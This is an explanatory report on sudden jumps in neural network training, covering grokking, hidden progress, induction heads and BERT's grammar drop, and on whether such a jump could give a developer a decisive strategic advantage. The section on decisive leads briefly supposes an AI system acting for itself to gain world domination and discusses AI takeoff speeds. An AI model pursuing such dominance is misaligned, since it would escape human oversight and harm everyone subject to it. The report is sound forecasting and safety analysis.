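# Sudden jumps in neural network training and whether one could give a decisive lead

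## What a jump and a decisive lead are

Neural networks, the programs behind modern artificial intelligence, sometimes acquire a skill suddenly. A network may do no better than chance on a task through much of its training, then learn to perform it well within a short stretch. Researchers have studied this effect in language models and in small networks that do arithmetic, where one form of it is called grokking. If training can produce a large new ability with little warning, or if one new technique can solve a class of problems that earlier systems could not, the first developer to achieve this might gain a lead that no rival can close. But rivals might build something as good before the leader has done much with it.

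### How developers train a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Simple units arranged in layers carry out the calculation, and each connection between units has a strength, which is a number. These numbers make up most of the network's parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the training algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes, and that the network comes to represent patterns no programmer wrote into it.

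For a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the correct token the probability p, its error there is −ln p: about 0.7 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss is the average of these errors over a large body of text:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(correct token, given the text before it)

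Lower is better, and two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text and the same measure.

At each step of training, the software runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It also occasionally saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, that researchers can test later. In the Pythia models, a family of small language models that many researchers use for this purpose, a training run lasts 143,000 steps and produces 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten in the first 512 steps, and then one every thousand steps. This spacing limits how precisely researchers can tell how suddenly a skill appeared, since a skill that is missing at one checkpoint and present at the next may have taken ten steps to appear or nine hundred.

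Developers train large language models in at least two stages. The first is pretraining, the text prediction just described, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Further stages refine the model. The most important here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. The whole process, from the initial random parameters to the finished model, is called a training run.

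### Three curves

People who talk about sudden progress in AI may have any of three graphs in mind. All three show ability on the vertical axis, but each has a different quantity on the horizontal axis.

The within-run curve plots ability against training step for a single network. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, drew such curves for Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size, each from a different random starting point. In one test, the model was given a sequence of numbers that began to repeat and had to continue it. The probability it assigned to the right answer stayed very small for thousands of steps, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Runs of the same size jumped at different steps. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and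 some of the smaller ones never did.

Loss usually shows no such jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden gains on particular groups of examples are frequent throughout training, but that averaging the loss over all examples hides them. As a hypothetical example, if a skill matters for one token in ten thousand, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.0004, which is too small to notice on a plot.

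The scaling curve plots ability against the size of the model, or the computation spent on training it, with each point representing a separate finished model. Here too the loss falls regularly, following a power law as models and datasets grow. *What do Language Models Learn and When* (2026) notes that this relationship holds across many orders of magnitude but does not show what the model is learning. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how abrupt gains in skill can produce a smooth loss curve. It supposes that skills come in discrete chunks, that networks learn the most frequently used chunks first, and that the frequency of use falls off as a power law. Each extra chunk then reduces the loss by less than the one before, and these reductions add up to the observed curve. The evidence is solid for toy datasets and tentative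 for large language models.

A jump within a training run may or may not produce an apparent jump on the scaling curve. In the repetition test, a researcher who trained one model of each size might see the two smaller models fail and the largest succeed, and report an emergent ability, meaning one that is near chance level in small models and appears in larger ones. Training ten models of each size would instead show the share of successful runs rising with size, reaching ten out of ten at 160 million parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that a smooth trend can also look like a sudden jump when only five models are spread over many orders of magnitude.

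The calendar curve plots the best ability anyone has achieved against the date. It is the curve that matters for competition, and the one furthest removed from what happens inside a network. A skill may appear abruptly at step 60,000 of a training run, but customers and rivals see only the finished model months later, and the calendar curve does not move if last year's model already had the skill. Conversely, a developer that uses a hundred times as much computation on its next model as on its last may surprise everyone on release day even if its scaling curve is smooth.

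DeepMind's safety planning relies on this distinction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general ability will not leap relative to computation, data and research effort, but it makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, research effort itself could surge, and progress that looks sudden over time would still be on trend relative to that effort. The assumption is reasonable for planning safety tests, but less reassuring to a rival, for whom calendar time matters.

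### How large a jump is

Calling an advance "sudden" or "huge" invites argument, so a common unit helps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, counts years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* asks how long the old trend would have taken to deliver the same improvement, and subtracts the time that actually passed:

size of the jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

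If the best score on a test rose from 40 points in January 2020 to 60 in January 2025, progress averaged 4 points a year. If a new model then scores 100 in January 2026, its 40-point gain equals ten years of progress at that rate but took one year, so the jump is nine years. A second analyst might instead treat the earlier growth as exponential, with scores rising by a factor of 1.5 every five years. At that rate, going from 60 to 100 would take about 6.3 years, so the jump would be about 5.3 years. Both trends fit the two earlier scores exactly. For this reason, AI Impacts reserves "robust" for cases where a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend.

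The subtraction keeps an advance that arrives on time from counting as a jump. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress at once, the measure is zero. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it measures at least ten years and large if it measures at least a hundred.

Those thresholds suit ships and bridges better than AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The record score has lately risen by about 14 points a year. A ten-year jump at that pace would be some 140 points, more than the gap between a weak small model of 2023, at about 54, and the record of November 2026, at 174. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem in writing before answering. It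 scored 136.6, against a previous best of 130.0 in June. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without this feature, the jump was a little under eleven months. Record scores alone had risen by nearer 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to that June, and at that rate the jump was about two years. Either figure is tiny by the standards of AI Impacts. Whether a year or two is small in a race between AI developers depends on how quickly the others move.

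The measure doesn't work for a quantity that rises from zero, because the past rate of progress is zero and the jump comes out infinite. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) therefore sets such firsts aside (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). A technique that opens a new class of problems is one of these firsts, since the number of solved problems in the class was zero before it. AI Impacts argues that an important first should also move some broader quantity with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that one can look for the jump there. This works if the broader quantity responds promptly, but it works less well if the holder keeps the ability secret or its main use is military.

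### Jumps and trend breaks

A jump changes the level of ability once, while a trend break changes the rate of progress and so keeps changing the level for as long as it lasts. The two often happen together. In AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the ceramic superconductor YBCO beat the record for superconducting temperature in 1987 by 140 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

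The difference matters a lot in a race. Say two developers are at 100 points on some index and each gains 10 a year. If a jump puts one of them at 120, it has a two-year lead, which it will still have a decade later if nothing else changes. If one developer instead finds a way to gain 20 points a year, it has no lead at first, but it leads by 20 points after two years and by 50 after five. If both developers find the faster method, neither gains on the other, however dramatic the break looks to the public.

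Reasoning models seem to have sped up progress at several labs. Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year since they arrived, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each held the record in that time. The size of the speed-up depends somewhat on the measure. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. That index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

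When a surprising result first appears, nobody can tell whether it is a jump or the start of a trend break. AI Impacts generally waits for a second surprise in a row before it recognises a new trend. The latest record can't yet be classified either way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, while the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the new score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models and that AI's own contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that this is only one data point.

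### What would make a lead decisive

A five-point lead on an index is a commercial lead. It can help a company win customers, revenue and recruits, and at the recent pace it amounts to a little over four months of progress. A decisive strategic advantage is much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014, and EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as strategic superiority "sufficient to allow an agent to achieve complete world domination". The agent could be a company, a government that controls one, or an AI system acting for itself.

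Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination is also much harder than destruction, since it may require safety from every existing or future attack. Several states can destroy cities with nuclear weapons, but none of them rules the world. An AI developer could therefore be far ahead, very rich and quite dangerous without being close to a decisive lead.

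For a sudden advance to give a decisive lead, four things must happen in order: a jump occurs, it greatly increases the model's overall ability, its owner can use it, and the lead lasts long enough for that use to succeed.

Many sudden jumps in one skill would raise overall ability much less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that when thousands of researchers work towards a valuable goal, the work divides into subproblems. If the goal requires solving all of them, sudden success on one leaves the others as the bottleneck. For example, a model that abruptly becomes brilliant at finding software flaws, but still loses track of a plan after an hour, cannot run a hacking campaign. If the subproblems are alternative routes to the same goal, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and a leap in one adds only a little. One exception would be a radically different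 training technique that starts well above everything before it, which the paper considers unlikely but does not rule out.

A company can only use an ability it knows about, and companies do not always know what their models can do. The same paper predicts that users will discover abilities the developer missed, and warns that outsiders might find ways to get much more out of models already on sale. A jump of that kind would reach every customer at once and give nobody a lead. Software is also easy to copy, but AI Impacts argues that copying amplifies a jump without creating one, because the copies normally replace slightly worse software that was already running everywhere.

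A lead lasts long enough to be decisive if its owner can turn the ability into an unassailable position before rivals catch up. Eight months is enough if securing that position takes a week, but not if it takes three years.

If each of the four links had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 1 in 16 chance. But the links depend on each other, and a jump large enough to matter for overall ability would make the later ones easier. A developer could also become dominant without a jump, by keeping a trend break to itself and gradually pulling ahead.

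Informed people disagree about every step of this argument. AI Impacts finds no compelling argument for a large discontinuity near AGI but treats the question as open. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the researcher Paul Christiano as expecting a slightly worse version of any transformative system to come first, while the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects sharp thresholds. They also disagree about what a leader could do with a superior system and whether rivals would have months or days to respond.

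## Sudden learning in small networks

The clearest jumps within a training run occur in networks that learn one simple task and are many thousands of times smaller than a commercial language model. Researchers can train such a network quickly on a single chip, repeat the run with different settings, and in a few cases work out exactly what the trained network computes. They can then check whether the network was changing internally while its score stayed flat, and whether anyone could have predicted the jump.

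### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in missing entries in tables. One table covered division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The researchers gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on half of the entries and tested it on the other half.

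The network answered the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but it had only memorised them. It showed very little sign of solving unseen equations until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on those then climbed and came close to perfect near step one million. Someone who stopped training after fifty times as many steps as the network needed to fit its training set would still have concluded that it could not learn division. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking.

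How sudden this looks depends on the plot. The climb is steep on a logarithmic axis, which gives each tenfold increase in steps the same width. On an ordinary axis it would fill most of the run, since some 900,000 steps separate the first signs of generalisation from near-perfect accuracy. Grokking is always delayed, but it is not always quick. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) reports timings for a transformer that learned modular addition. The network had memorised its training set by epoch 476, an epoch being one pass through the training examples. Its loss on unseen examples fell between epochs 2,390 and 9,830, so the drop lasted nearly four times as long as the wait between memorisation and the start of the drop.

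The time a network takes to generalise depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries available for training, Power and colleagues found that removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, the training and test curves moved together and the delay largely disappeared. On a few tables, the network never generalised within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training entries, even when they made up 95% of the table.

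### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the calculation a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. In each of five runs from different random starting points, the network memorised those pairs early and generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

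The finished network adds numbers by turning them into rotations. It represents a number a as the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. Counting up through all 113 numbers makes a whole number of turns, so the wrap-around of modular arithmetic comes for free. The middle of the network then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

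cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, for every candidate answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the correct sum.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full cycle of 113. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

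Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher. Deleting everything except those five cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly leftover noise.

Because they knew the finished algorithm, they could look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before the visible jump. Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the new circuit would do alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs, so it measures how well the network would do from memory alone.

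These measures divide the run into three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The training loss falls. The loss on unseen pairs and the restricted loss both stay high.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The ordinary loss curves are flat, but the restricted loss starts to fall and the excluded loss rises. The network is coming to depend on the circuit for answers it used to produce from memory.
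- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised component shrinks away, and the loss on unseen pairs drops.

The visible jump therefore comes after the network has built the circuit. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last two phases to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. The circuit gets the training pairs right with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. The network took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and it did not grok at all without weight decay or a similar restraint.

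*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, describes a more general version of this explanation, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete and differ in efficiency. This version predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised slips back to memorisation, and in "semi-grokking", a network generalises late and only partly. Because it predicted these effects before they were observed, this version deserves more confidence than an explanation that only fits a known curve.

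The method is of limited use as a warning system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so nobody watching the run at epoch 5,000 would have known which five frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### Grokking and abrupt learning

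In grokking, the training loss is already near zero when performance on unseen examples jumps. In abrupt learning, the training loss plateaus and then falls suddenly, and performance on unseen examples improves at the same time. An explanation of one may not fit the other, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, produced abrupt learning in a network that could not memorise its training examples, because every step used a new random batch. They also turned weight decay off. The input was a list of sixteen numbers, and the network had to copy the first one and then give the sum, modulo 17, of each neighbouring pair. It soon learned to copy the first number but then stopped improving, and for a time about 80% of its output symbols matched the symbol that followed. Then the loss dropped and the network solved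 the whole task.

Slow learning of attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each output draws on each earlier position, was a cause of the plateau, at least in this network. To add a pair, the network must attend to the two correct positions. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on those positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, this share grew noticeably while the loss barely moved. Multiplying attention to the correct positions by ten during training shortened the plateau, and scaling it down to a half or a fifth lengthened it. Starting a new network with the trained attention layer and embeddings (the stored representations of the symbols) removed the plateau almost entirely, but starting with other trained parts did not help.

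Abrupt learning is the better comparison for language model pretraining, because most of the text is new to the model. Gopalani and Hu found the same repetitive output, and a similar loss of variety in internal states, early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, another open model family. They did not show that a jump in a language model has the same cause.

### Why smooth training gives a plateau and then a drop

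The training procedure does not change when a jump occurs. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) used a network simple enough to solve exactly to show why a jump requires no such change.

In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by a parameter a and then by a second parameter b. Its overall strength is u = ab, and the correct strength is s. Take the error to be ½(s − ab)². Training moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, at a speed proportional to the slope:

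da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

The speed of a is proportional to b, and the speed of b is proportional to a. When both are close to zero, neither can move quickly, however large the error. If they start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u, and the strength changes at the rate

du/dt = b(da/dt) + a(db/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

The factor u makes learning slow at the start, and the factor (s − u) makes it slow at the end. Separating the variables and integrating gives ln(u/(s − u)) = 2st + constant. With a starting strength of u₀, this becomes

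u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the network is half-trained when (1/u₀ − 1)e^(−2t) = 1, at t = ½ ln 999, or about 3.5. The rise from 10% to 90% takes ½ ln 81, or about 2.2. One unit of time is 1/(learning rate) steps, so at a learning rate of 0.001 it is 1,000 steps.

If the starting strength is 0.000001 instead, the network reaches half-learning at ½ ln 999,999, or about 6.9. This start is a thousand times smaller, which doubles the wait but doesn't change how long the rise takes.

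| Time | Strength, starting from 0.001 | Strength, starting from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.140 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.899 |

The two networks follow the same curve, 3.5 units of time apart. At time 4, an outside tester would say that only one has the skill, but by time 8 they are nearly level. If two developers were in this position, the leader's advantage would look total for a while and then disappear without the follower doing anything new.

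The table also shows hidden progress. During the plateau, the strength grows by a factor of about 7.4 in every unit of time. An observer who could measure it would see exponential growth from the beginning, but the error hardly changes until the strength is large enough to matter. The plateau occurs because the network multiplies two parameters that both start small. A network with a single parameter w would follow dw/dt = s − w, so it would learn fastest at the very start and have no plateau.

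Real data contain many relationships of different strengths, and the network learns the strong ones first. From a start of 0.001, a relationship with s = 2 reaches half-strength at time 1.9, one with s = 1 at 3.5, and one with s = 0.5 at 6.2. The total error therefore falls in steps. With thousands of relationships, the steps would merge into a smooth curve, much as in the quantization model of language models.

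The exact solution requires a linear network, uncorrelated inputs, and small, balanced initial weights. Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network followed nearly the same curves on their task, but they caution that the match probably depends on the problem. The equation shows that gradual training can produce sudden results, but developers can't use it to predict when a particular model will acquire a particular skill, because that depends on starting strengths nobody knows how to measure.

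### Hidden progress on a harder problem

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether some jumps are luck, with the network searching at random until it finds the solution. They used sparse parity, a problem where luck seems the natural explanation. The input is a string of n bits, and the correct answer depends only on whether a particular k of them contain an odd or even number of ones. The network is not told which k bits count.

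If 3 of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible trios. A guess with two of the right bits and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than chance, so accuracy doesn't show when a guess is close. Barak and colleagues nevertheless found that networks of many designs learned the task for strings of up to 30 bits, of which up to 4 mattered. In most designs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly, but in two it declined steadily from the start.

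Several observations suggest that the networks did not find the solution by luck. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but in a million trials no network finished far ahead of the typical time. The waiting time depended heavily on the initial parameters and much less on which examples the network saw. Widening the network would speed up a random search by running more guesses in parallel, but here it brought diminishing returns, so a developer could not have got past this plateau simply by using a larger model.

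The gradient is the set of slopes that determines each parameter's adjustment. Even at the first step, its values for the bits that matter differ slightly from its values for the rest, and training gradually amplifies the difference. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance any parameter had moved from its starting value and found that it grew throughout the plateau.

They also proved a result for an idealised network that multiplies k sums together. When k is at least 3, the share of training time that the network spends with an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the strings get longer. Pure guessing gives an error of 50%. This is a more extreme form of the two-parameter equation, because each factor changes at a rate that depends on the product of all the others, so more factors mean a slower start and a sharper finish. A skill that requires many parts to work together could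 behave in the same way, with almost all of the training happening before any result is visible.

These runs used fresh examples at every step, so the networks learned abruptly. When Barak and colleagues instead reused a small fixed sample for the same task, the networks first memorised it and generalised later, a pattern known as grokking.

### When one jump lifts several skills

A jump matters more for a lead if it improves many abilities at once. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) studies how this could happen. It defines an ability as emergent only if several tasks improve together and the model has just learned structure in the data that those tasks share.

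Their transformer learned an artificial language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, each belonging to one of ten classes. Rules determined which words could go together. For example, a man could walk but a telephone could not. The model had to write valid sentences, unscramble jumbled ones, and build sentences from given words. It trained on a new batch of text at every step.

The model learned grammar first, within about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, its score on the rules linking subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to near-perfect. Its scores on unscrambling and building sentences rose suddenly soon afterwards. Lubana and colleagues argue that not knowing these shared rules had limited the model on both tasks. This is a small example of one advance removing a bottleneck for several skills, though all of them belonged to one artificial language.

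The model took longer to learn rules about descriptions, such as which things can be tall. There were too many valid combinations for the training text to include them all, so the model had to infer the rest. Suppose the text includes a man walking, a lawyer walking, and a stoic man. The model can link "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walks" and "man", even if the two never appeared together. Each observed pair can be drawn as a line between a noun and a property, and a chain of lines allows an inference.

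Percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered links join up, describes what happens as lines accumulate. At first they form many small, separate clusters. Near a critical number of lines, the clusters merge into one that spans much of the network of words. With E nouns and K properties, and lines placed at random, the threshold is at about

number of observed pairs ≈ √(E × K)

For 100 nouns and 10,000 properties, this is 1,000 pairs out of a possible million. Having four times as many properties doubles the threshold.

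The experiment partly agreed with this. The point at which the model began to generalise about descriptions scaled with the square root of the number of properties, as the theory predicts. The point at which it began to unscramble descriptive sentences scaled with the number of properties to the power 1.5, and to a power close to 2 after the researchers doubled the number of nouns. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either of these exponents, even though they designed the language themselves.

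The percolation threshold is also closer to a trend break than to a jump. Past the threshold, the largest cluster grows continuously, and the model's score on descriptions rose the same way, from a plateau of about 15% to roughly 30–35% by the end of the run. A rival watching such a curve would see progress resume but would not face a sudden gap.

### The search for a general warning sign

Restricted loss works only for modular addition, and measuring attention to the right positions requires knowing which positions are right. A general warning sign would have to work without knowledge of the solution. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for such a sign in the shape of a network's internal states.

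The most promising measure, RankMe, estimates how many independent directions those states use. RankMe is 10 if activity spreads evenly over ten directions and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication. In every case RankMe fell sharply within about the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. On the hard tasks, the network began to give correct answers only after that. Larger networks usually learned the hard tasks sooner. The smallest network took 6,900 steps to learn to multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit number, and the largest took 3,400.

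The fall in RankMe came before the skill in 100% of the hard cases, but this order was almost guaranteed. The fall happened early for every task, and Billa labelled tasks as hard when they took thousands of steps to learn.

The test on real language models has a similar problem. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, RankMe for a set of logic puzzles reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. The model scored 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Billa puts the gap between the warning and the skill at about 49,000 steps. RankMe fell and recovered on the same schedule in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, but that model's score peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%, so an observer relying on RankMe would have expected a skill that the model never properly acquired.

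Billa acknowledges that the measure does not show which of several hard tasks a network will learn first, and that one hard task in one larger model is weak evidence. There was no warning for easy tasks, because the network learned them while RankMe was still falling. More tasks are easy for a larger model, so a developer with a much larger model might get less warning before it learns a given skill.

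### What carries over to large models

Researchers have studied grokking for four years without agreeing on an explanation. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reviews eleven proposed mechanisms, including competition between circuits, a drift towards simpler solutions, and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. It concludes that no single mechanism explains all the observations and that several may act at different stages of a run. It also reports a recent finding of "anti-grokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability with further training.

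Researchers disagree most sharply about whether weight decay is necessary. Bertolotti and Cazzola list eight papers in which networks generalised without it and three that found it necessary. In the two best-known experiments, Nanda and colleagues needed weight decay or a substitute, while Power and colleagues switched it off for their million-step run to emphasise how late generalisation can come. These results may be compatible, because random noise from small batches, or instability in the training algorithm, can restrain a network much as weight decay does. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that grokking still occurred in one experiment with plain training and no weight decay, and concludes that parameters need not shrink for grokking to occur.

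Nanda and colleagues set weight decay to 1, ten times the value in Billa's experiments. If strong weight decay drives the cleanup phase, a model trained with weaker decay might clean up much more slowly or never show a distinct jump, which matters for any forecast about large models.

Researchers can also create or remove the delay by changing the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables, where it does. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking outside neural networks too, in linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data.

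Theorists can calculate the delay in such simple models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that the delay follows from the sample size, the strength of regularisation (weight decay and similar restraints) and the geometry of the problem. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds the starting parameters and the strength of the signal. In *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, Luo and Gagné (2026) derive how the delay changes with the learning rate and the batch size. A long plateau is therefore partly the result of choices that a developer or its rival could make differently.

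Repeated data is a larger obstacle to applying this work to frontier models. By the time the modular addition network grokked, it had seen the same 3,800 or so pairs about 10,000 times. Power and colleagues' division network had about 400,000 parameters and fewer than 5,000 training equations, so it could easily memorise them all. A language model is pretrained on far more text than it has parameters, and it sees most of that text only once or a few times. Lubana and colleagues argue that explanations of grokking that begin with perfect memorisation are unlikely to account for jumps under those conditions. This objection doesn't apply to the linear network, sparse parity or Gopalani and Hu's experiments, because none of them depends on memorising a fixed training set.

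These studies are all limited by their tiny tasks. Nanda and colleagues point out that a single circuit solves modular addition, while larger models use many more circuits, and larger ones, on much harder tasks. Their analysis also took a great deal of manual work. One new circuit can raise a small network's only measured score from chance to perfect, but a commercial model that gains one may still be held back by other skills it lacks.

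The small experiments are also easy to repeat, and other researchers have reproduced grokking many times with the same tasks and similar settings. If a jump requires only ordinary training for long enough, a rival with comparable data can get it too, after a delay. A developer would need data, computation or a training method that others lacked to keep such a jump to itself.

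## Sudden learning in language-model pretraining

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, a language model learns thousands of skills from a single stream of text. Some of these skills also appear suddenly, and in a few cases researchers have identified the part of the network that changed.

### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They focused on the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, the name "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* is split into several tokens, and an induction head helps the model complete the name if it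 has already appeared.

This takes two heads working in sequence. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again. A head in an early layer records at B's position that A came just before it. The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the new A, finds the position with that record, and copies B into the prediction. The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training. A single-layer transformer cannot chain two heads this way.

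Olsson and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th, where it has more context to use. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there until the end. Because loss is −ln p, a difference of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to cause a small bump in the total loss.

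Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement, at least in small models. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, which normally takes two. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models developed it earlier. Deleting the induction heads from small models that contained only attention layers removed almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is a correlation across about 15 checkpoints. The jump also made the models worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

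Later work has partly explained how these heads form. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer's loss fell suddenly to near zero as the circuit formed, and its accuracy reached 99.99%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified transformer, the time before the heads emerge grows with the square of the context length. The individual heads may change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads slowly became more induction-like, and their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

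This jump gives no developer a competitive advantage. Every transformer with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues trained went through it, at about the same point regardless of size. In a large model, that point comes 1–2% of the way through training.

### Grammar in BERT

The second well-documented case is BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in words hidden at random in a passage. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it from several random starting points, and each time the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

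During this drop, some attention heads abruptly specialised in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This specialisation then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and BERT's score rose sharply on BLiMP, a test that pairs each grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. The internal change therefore came before the improvement in the test score. Both changes remained abrupt when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures.

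The researchers tested whether BERT needed the specialised heads by penalising attention between grammatically linked words. When the penalty lasted throughout training, BERT never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. Rewarding the same attention from the start lowered the loss early on but produced a worse model later. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps worked better than either, and the resulting model was ahead of ordinary BERT at step 100,000.

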